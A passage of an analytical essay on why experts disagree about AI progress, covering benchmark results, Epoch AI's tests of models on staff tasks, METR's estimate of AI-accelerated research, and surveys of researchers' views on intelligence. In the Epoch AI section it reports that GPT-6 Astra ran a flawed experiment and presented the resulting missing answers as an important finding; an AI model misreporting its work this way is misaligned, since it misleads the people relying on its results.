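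Hassabis's forecast has changed much less. In January 2025 he said three to five years, a range that at least touches the longer one in the table, which he gave two months later. In early 2026 he said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, which is compatible with even odds of reaching it by 2030 if he expects fast progress.

LeCun's forecast about invention failed most clearly. Nobody can retrieve a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem from memory if no one has written one. One could defend the forecast by limiting it to subjects in which no computer can check the answer, but that would revise it after the results came in.

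### Mathematics

The Navier–Stokes proof was one of several successes. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of research-level problems. The model had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic's newer model built such a proof in 30 hours two months later. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents' job was to write out an argument in a language that a computer can check line by line. Their success is better evidence of stamina and accuracy than of invention. Unlike the 2025 models that went wrong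 after 50 moves of the Tower of Hanoi, the agents worked with proof-checking software, which rejects a bad step so that the model can try again.

AI has progressed further in mathematics than in some other subjects, even within a single model. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an overall index and also calculates versions of it for single subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If the two scales are comparable, this six-point gap is larger than the four-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the overall index. The skill-stack view predicts this sort of unevenness. But 164 is still a very high score, and a strict version of the view gives no obvious reason why one model would be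 near the top in both subjects.

### Ordinary work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI also tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research articles and planning research. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

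*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which graders scored models' work against a list of requirements they would apply to a human employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, which the paper calls "still a failed task" because a manager would have sent every piece back. Small chances of error compound over a long list, so a model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 20 requirements would meet them all only 36% of the time.

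GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but still made a chart with far too much on it, while a human designer made a simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

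In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

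The two leading models roughly tied on the index, so its single score for general capability did not reflect a 17-point difference in usefulness. If the tasks and grading were the same in both months, Anthropic's model also gained 17 points between the tests and OpenAI's gained none. This fits poorly with the view that one underlying ability improves everything together. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes something similar in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), where he writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

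Other tests suggest that the weakness isn't limited to one employer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two runs in which agents dropped their most ambitious aims on the first day and never really changed course. In their own reviews, the agents found many of the faults that experts later pointed out, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half the budget unspent. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, and models had trouble learning from experience on it.

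Games can also quickly stop being difficult for AI models. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to finish the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. They also did fairly well at a sequel that came out in 2026, so they weren't relying only on what people had written about the original. At the hardest setting, top human players still won an estimated 85% of runs, compared with 20% for the best model.

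### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November METR, the evaluation organisation, published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

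METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. If that refers to the extra 0.9, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but it thought other factors had influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points to some possible factors, namely more computation per answer, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning, which developers began using within a few months of each other. On three of its four measures, reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models, while the fourth showed no acceleration.

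There are several reasons to treat the 1.9 with caution. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Different ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The figures also cover only well-specified tasks, so it is unclear how far they apply to more complex work, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

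Even so, this is the best evidence yet on the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. AI is helping to build better AI, so the feedback Yudkowsky described seems to exist. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for this by July. So far, though, the feedback has doubled the pace of progress over about a year, which is much slower than a leap in weeks. People also remain necessary. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

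Hanson has been right about locality so far. In October the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points of each other on Epoch AI's index, and the best model with downloadable weights was six to seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity. Hanson's view of Cyc has held up less well, since LLMs have overtaken Cyc. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than his 2008 position implied. His main forecast was about "some point" in AI's development, so a year of doubled speed can't refute it.

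### Why proofs can come before office work

Many people now say that AI does well on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Easy checking helps during training because developers can automatically reward a model for every correct answer, so it can practise on millions of problems. It also helps when the model is in use, because the model can make many attempts and keep one that passes.

A model with a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 independent attempts, and a proof checker will identify it. But if the model writes 500 reports, 1% of them good, and a judge approves every good report and 10% of the bad ones, the judge will approve about 55 reports, of which only five are good. A model that rates its own work above better human work is probably a worse judge than this one.

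Hassabis gave this explanation in January 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation made its point about exact feedback in March, both before the Epoch AI tests. LLMs were already good at mathematics by then, so the explanation deserves little credit for predicting that. It deserves more credit for the results on office work, because those tests came later and the models did worst at the open-ended parts.

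Some of the contrast comes from the way people count successes. A proof of a famous conjecture makes news no matter how many attempts failed, whereas Epoch AI gave each model one attempt and averaged the results. A fairer comparison would give a model one attempt at each of a hundred randomly chosen open problems, or give it 500 attempts at an Epoch AI report and have an experienced editor choose the best. But this can't be the whole explanation, because FrontierMath also counts the problems a model fails to solve, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it.

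People who hold the skill-stack view can say that proving theorems and judging what belongs in a chart are different skills, and that developers have trained the first much more. This explanation fits the results well, but it is mostly after the fact. The view does not imply that AI would learn to prove theorems first, and its supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Moravec's paradox doesn't help much either, because it concerns seeing and moving, and an untidy chart is a different kind of failure.

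The general-search view allows two explanations. Pessimists about LLMs can say, much as the ARC Prize Foundation did, that mathematics was never a good test of the general ability. This conflicts with the older habit of treating difficult proofs as a high point of general intelligence, as Newell and Simon's early work on logic suggests. Optimists can say that the models already have the ability but don't know enough about a particular workplace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". But the optimists' explanation also came after the results, and Epoch AI had given its models the background that a new employee would have. One could test this explanation by giving a model the feedback that an employee gets over six weeks and seeing whether its later work needs fewer corrections.

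A supporter of the tool-extended view would point out that a model working on a proof has an excellent tool, the proof checker, and that no comparable tool exists for deciding whether a report has found the right message. Supporters did predict that tools and teams would help, and the agents that wrote the Fermat proof are a good example. But supporters did not predict that office work would lag. The models at Epoch AI had software, files and their own account, so a lack of equipment doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra misread its failed experiment. The model failed to supervise the work, a skill Engelbart would have placed under executive capability.

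These explanations predict different results on tasks that are either mathematical or easy to check, but not both. If easy checking is the main cause, models should be reliable at office work such as reconciling a company's accounts, where a program can tell whether the totals agree, and poor at choosing which conjecture is worth a year's effort, which no program can score quickly. If models have simply learned mathematics well, they should be better at choosing conjectures than at other open-ended judgements. The stronger results in coding and data analysis at Epoch AI tend to support the first explanation, although developers have also trained models very heavily on code.

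## Whether theories of intelligence explain the disagreement

Researchers can test how much easy checking matters by giving models new tasks, but they have to study the experts to learn whether implicit theories of intelligence make experts disagree. If these theories contribute to the disagreement, experts who judge the same AI results differently should also differ in what they think intelligence is, even when they have similar jobs and use words the same way.

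### The same criteria, different verdicts

The survey that comes closest to testing this is by Højer and colleagues, who collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025, mostly from academics. They listed ten possible criteria of intelligence, each with a short definition. Respondents marked the criteria that were relevant to their own use of the word, and then the ones they thought current LLM-based systems lacked:

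| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Solving familiar kinds of problem | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
| Interacting with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

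People from different fields, sectors and career stages chose much the same criteria. The only two significant differences involved the least popular criteria. Postdocs were less likely to choose having a body, and students were less likely to choose interacting with an environment.

Respondents agreed much less about whether current LLM-based systems were intelligent. About 29% said they were, and 71% said they were not. Most senior researchers (77%) said no, while most students (56%) said yes. Computational linguists were the most sceptical, with 86% saying no, compared with about 55% of cognitive scientists. The 16% of respondents who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely than others to call LLMs intelligent, although their criteria for intelligence were not significantly different.

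None of these associations was strong. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the verdict's association was 0.16 with career stage, 0.27 with field and 0.21 with wanting to create intelligent technology.

These results count against the simplest version of the claim, that experts reach different verdicts because they apply different criteria. Only 14% of respondents left generalisation out of their criteria for intelligence. Even if all of them had called LLMs intelligent, they would make up less than half of the people who did, so most of the people who called LLMs intelligent must have thought generalisation was part of intelligence.

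Theories of intelligence could still explain some of the disagreement in a subtler way, because the survey had no questions about how these abilities are related or what would count as having them. If a model learned to check English contracts and then did well on Scottish ones, someone with the skill-stack view might call that generalisation, while someone with the general-search view might first want to see the model learn an unfamiliar board game. Both would have marked generalisation as a criterion in the survey. Respondents were almost evenly split over whether LLMs lack generalisation, so one would expect different theories to have an effect here.

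But other differences could have the same effect. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 might answer differently from someone who used one every day, even if they shared a theory of intelligence. Højer and colleagues compared groups of respondents but didn't test whether each person's criteria predicted that person's verdict. They published the responses, so another researcher could easily run this analysis.

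Slightly fewer respondents called autonomous LLM-based agents intelligent than called chatbots intelligent. This fits poorly with the tool-extended view, since agents usually have more tools. But the difference was small, and respondents may have been thinking about how often the agents of 2024 went wrong.

The survey also shows how hard it is to ask about intelligence. Nearly half the respondents did not mark a body as something that systems like ChatGPT lack, perhaps because they took "lacking" to mean lacking something a system needs. Another 86 people answered only part of the survey, and many stopped just after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues suspect that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean by intelligence. That would fit with their theories being mostly implicit, but some people may have stopped because they were busy.

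Højer and colleagues also mention a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers by Julian Michael and co-authors. Its 327 respondents were evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Two years later, only 36% of Højer and colleagues' respondents marked understanding as something that current systems lacked. Opinion probably shifted, but the comparison is rough because the samples were different and respondents who left the box unmarked did not necessarily believe that models understand.

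### What scaling "existing systems" meant

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports on a survey of 475 respondents by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling existing AI systems would produce AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in academia.

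It is unclear what the respondents were doubting. The survey accompanied a panel that worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, as reasoning models were arriving. One respondent might have been thinking of larger models trained to predict text, and another of models that also learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Højer and colleagues describe the AAAI's findings as scepticism that neural approaches will be enough to match people's general intelligence, which is a much broader doubt. Someone could think that larger LLMs won't lead to AGI but that another kind of neural network will.

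Since then developers have scaled their systems, but they have also trained models to reason for longer, kept that reasoning from one step to the next, connected models to proof checkers and run dozens of agents together. Someone who holds the tool-extended view could say that these additions make a new kind of system, so the doubters were right that scaling alone would not be enough. Someone else could say that the network at the centre still learns in much the same way. By most definitions AGI has not arrived, so the 76% could still be right under either reading.

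More than 60% of respondents also thought that a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least 50% symbolic. A model that writes Python programs and sends proofs to a checker routinely uses symbolic software. But researchers haven't agreed how to calculate what percentage of such a system is symbolic, so both sides can cite the mathematical results of 2026 as support.

The panel's specific complaints are easier to check. It said that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and had no structured memory of past events. Agents have since worked for days on a single proof, and a harness can now supply much of the missing memory. Learning from experience still seems to be a weakness, judging by Epoch AI's board-game benchmark.

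### Disagreement and uncertainty among forecasters

Forecasts about definite events avoid some of these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about AI roughly once a month. They include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also asks members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events).

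Murphy and colleagues separated disagreement among experts from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, two experts might forecast the percentage of American working hours in which people will use AI in 2030. One expects 10% and the other 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each expert's own variance is 10², or 100. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from disagreement and half from the experts' own uncertainty.

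The panel's real forecasts were close to this example. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 51% of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. Even a perfect explanation of why experts disagree would therefore account for only about half of the spread.

Theories of intelligence could matter a little more than that if some experts are unsure which theory is right. One panellist described feeling torn "between competing narratives", one about hype and a shortage of training data and the other about people's reluctance to accept that intelligence isn't unique to them. Someone in that position will give a wide range, which the calculation will count as uncertainty rather than disagreement.

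An expert's profession made little difference to what they expected AI to do. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between the four groups of experts and found statistically significant differences in 32, when about 20 would be expected by chance. In Højer and colleagues' survey, by contrast, field was associated with whether people called LLMs intelligent. A researcher's field may affect how they use the word "intelligent" more than what they expect AI to do. However, LEAP's categories are broad, and comparing economists with computer scientists would miss any disagreement between linguists and neuroscientists.

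We learn more from the experts' written reasons than from their professions. One expert thought that progress in the two and a half years since ChatGPT came out gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five years. Another called the previous three years' progress "qualitatively immense". They drew opposite conclusions from much the same results. However, neither remark shows what the expert thinks intelligence is.

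Some of the experts' answers about mathematics reflect different theories of intelligence. The panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which only one had been solved. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%. Sceptics often wrote that such problems need "deep conceptual breakthroughs", and one expert thought current AI could apply known techniques but not do creative mathematics. Optimists pointed out that mathematics has a clear structure and that its answers can be checked.

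The median expert gave this only a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027. LLMs produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the list, more than a year before that date. The sceptics forecast badly here because of their view of what LLMs are, while the optimists deserve some credit for mentioning verification in 2025.

Many other reasons had nothing to do with intelligence. Experts who expected slow progress mentioned electricity, the cost of computing and a lack of good data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes deep disagreement even among people whose forecasts agree in direction. Some attributed the rapid building of data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without extra staff.

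Forecasts of AGI are therefore weak evidence of the forecasters' theories. An expert who thinks a shortage of power stations will slow AI down could name the same year as one who thinks LLMs lack an essential ability. The institute's April and May 2026 wave of questions provided better evidence, because it covered which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040 as well as when to expect it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI for its question about dates. The system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, and cost no more than five times as much. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that did happen, the median date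 was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

The same wave repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. About three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within a point of their first answer. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so even a shift of less than a point could be a substantial response to the year's fast progress.

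### How much depends on the question

Some apparent disagreement comes from how questions are worded. In LEAP's first wave, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the best match. On average, they forecast 23% for rapid progress. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

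A post on the EA Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. An expert could be 95% sure that most of the panel will choose slow progress and still expect 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. The institute accepted the point and corrected its report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

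The post's other objection was that even the slow scenario contained a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load some dishwashers. There was no option for stagnation, so the choices may have led people to expect more progress. One of the report's authors replied that anyone who expected less could still choose the slow scenario as the best match, and that some respondents thought it had already come true. Experts evidently disagreed about what AI could do in 2025, so their disagreement about 2030 is not surprising.

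An older and much larger survey shows a bigger effect. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116.

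An occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close together. They are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made people think of more obstacles. Or respondents may think that a job requires what Engelbart called executive capability as well as the ability to do each task. In that case, part of the gap would come from a theory of intelligence, not just from confusing questions.

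Another effect in the same survey is harder to connect with any theory of intelligence. When Grace and colleagues asked people to name the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, the answer was 17 years away. When they used the same definition but supplied the years and asked for probabilities, the 50% point was 34 years away. A 17-year gap between two experts' dates for AGI could therefore come from how each was asked, which is worth checking before looking for a deeper reason.

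### Employers, professions and values

Another possible explanation for the disagreement is that people believe what suits their employers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI will automate AI research. Most of those at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to this through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome.

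The researchers offered several explanations for the difference:

- **Money:** companies depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.
- **Reputation:** an academic who talks about runaway AI progress risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while one company researcher said that managers encouraged such discussions.
- **Selection:** people who already believe in rapid progress leave universities to join the companies.
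- **Experience:** company staff have watched their own models overcome one supposed obstacle after another.

If the disagreement comes mostly from money or reputation, one should discount what the affected people say. If it comes from experience, the company researchers may know something that the academics don't. Selection doesn't explain why some people believed in rapid progress in the first place, and their theories of intelligence could be part of the reason.

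Following people who change jobs could begin to separate selection from the influence of the workplace. Someone whose forecasts become more optimistic only after joining a company has responded to something there, while someone who was already optimistic reflects selection. Field and colleagues interviewed four former employees of leading AI companies, whose views were mixed, but they interviewed each person only once.

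The study is better suited to finding explanations than to measuring them. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part. The interviewers asked some participants to recommend colleagues who disagreed with them, which may have made the divide look sharper. One researcher identified the themes alone, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions into categories for the charts. Some participants did not fit the pattern, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

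LEAP's industry experts made much the same forecasts as the other experts, which suggests that the divide is smaller than the interviews imply. The two findings are compatible if company staff differ from academics mainly over whether AI can speed up its own development, because only a few of LEAP's early questions could have revealed that difference. LEAP's "industry" group is also broader than the staff of five leading AI companies.

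Some of the interviewees' comments sound like a theory of intelligence. Fifteen interviewees, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder for AI. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce a groundbreaking idea, because that takes "a deeper level of intelligence" than thinking of simple ones. Two others thought ideas were easy to generate and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. So people who agree that research consists of two abilities can still disagree about what the harder one involves.

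Professional boundaries could also matter. Højer and colleagues mention a dispute among language researchers about whether their main conference is an AI conference at all. A linguist may dislike the suggestion that their field is now a branch of AI, and may be reluctant to call an LLM intelligent. This could explain why computational linguists are so sceptical, but their knowledge of how language works and where models go wrong would explain it just as well.

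Values have a clearer effect on at least a few answers. One of Højer and colleagues' respondents called the idea of intelligence "deeply problematic" because of its origins in eugenics and racism, and objected to ranking people or other beings by it. Someone with this view might say an LLM isn't intelligent while agreeing with everyone else about what it can do. People who study how technology and society affect each other were more likely to strongly disagree that LLMs are intelligent. The survey didn't ask about values, so it is unknown whether theirs caused this.

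The best-supported of these rival explanations is that people mean different things by the same words, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned some of the wordings and could see the effect. The evidence for incentives comes mostly from what people say about their own and other workplaces. But neither explanation does much to explain why one expert treats a particular failure as decisive and another treats it as trivial. An employee with shares in an AI company has a reason to play down every failure, whether the model got lost in a new game or miscounted a row of checkers. A theory of intelligence should make someone take some failures more seriously than others, so a good test would look for that pattern.

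### A study that would measure the three views

No published survey appears to measure the skill-stack, general-search and tool-extended views directly. Højer and colleagues reviewed earlier surveys and found that most cover AI's effects rather than people's beliefs about what AI is. Their own criteria don't cover whether abilities are separate or what counts as part of an intelligent system. LEAP has asked which weaknesses the panel will regard as "serious cognitive limitations" of AI in 2030, but two people can name the same weakness and disagree about whether it affects AI's other abilities.

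A better study would start by measuring people's theories without mentioning LLMs, so that their opinions of current products had less influence. It could describe invented people, animals and machines, much as Sternberg and colleagues did with fictitious people in 1981, and ask for predictions:

- A machine has learned to repair clocks from a thousand examples. How much less practice will it need to learn to repair locks than one that has learned nothing?
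- A navigator does excellent work with charts and poor work without them. How well will she do on an unfamiliar ship that has charts?
- An animal solves one new kind of puzzle faster than any other animal in its group. How likely is it to be the fastest at the next kind?

The researchers would give each person a separate score for each view. They would also have to check that answers to similar questions correlate. If the answers don't correlate, the three views may be useful for analysing arguments but may not be views that people hold.

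Some weeks later, the same people would read about an invented AI system with a good record on many tasks. Each person would also read one of three reports of a failure, assigned at random. In the first, the system cannot work out the rule of a new puzzle that most people solve after seeing three examples, although it can read the puzzle and has plenty of time. In the second, it fails at one specialised job, such as reading old handwriting, that nobody trained it to do. In the third, it writes itself a useful note and then never reads it. Everyone would then forecast how well the system would do at ten other tasks.

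The views predict different changes to people's forecasts. People who score high on the general-search view should lower all ten forecasts after the puzzle failure. Those who score high on the skill-stack view should lower only their forecasts for similar tasks, whichever report they read. Those who score high on the tool-extended view should react most to the unread note, especially when a task is long and involves tools. If everyone reacted much the same way regardless of their scores, theories of intelligence would not explain why experts interpret failures differently.

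The study would also need forecasts about real AI systems, with definite outcomes and dates, and information about the rival explanations:

| Rival explanation | What to record or vary |
|---|---|
| Incentives | Employer, shares in AI companies, sources of research funding |
| Professional boundaries | Field, career stage, how far the person identifies with the field |
| Experience | Which models the person has used recently, and for what |
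| Meanings of words | Give a random half of the group exact definitions, and see whether disagreement shrinks |
| Values | Whether the person would regret a false alarm about AI more than a missed warning |

Researchers could then calculate how much of the disagreement the rival explanations account for and how much more the theory scores add. Suppose the rival explanations account for 20% of the variation between experts' forecasts. If adding the three theory scores raised this to 35%, the theories would be an important part of the explanation. If it rose only to 21%, the theories would hardly matter, even if they seemed to fit particular arguments well. A study would need about 170 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 5 percentage points, so a panel the size of LEAP would be large enough.

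People with opposing opinions should help write the questions, because a supporter of one view might describe the others in ways that nobody would accept. The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach, known as adversarial collaboration, in a 2024 project. It has also published software to identify the questions most likely to be cruxes, meaning those whose answers would change people's minds about a larger issue. One such question for the three views is whether extra training in mathematics helps a model with unrelated tasks.

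Even a strong association between researchers' theories of intelligence and their opinions of AI wouldn't show which came first. Someone who has already decided that LLMs are overrated might adopt whichever theory makes the models' failures look worst. Asking the same people again every few months would help. If their theories predicted how they later reacted to new results, the theories would probably explain some of the disagreement. If their opinions of AI changed first and their theories followed, the theories would look more like justifications, and the disagreement would need another explanation.
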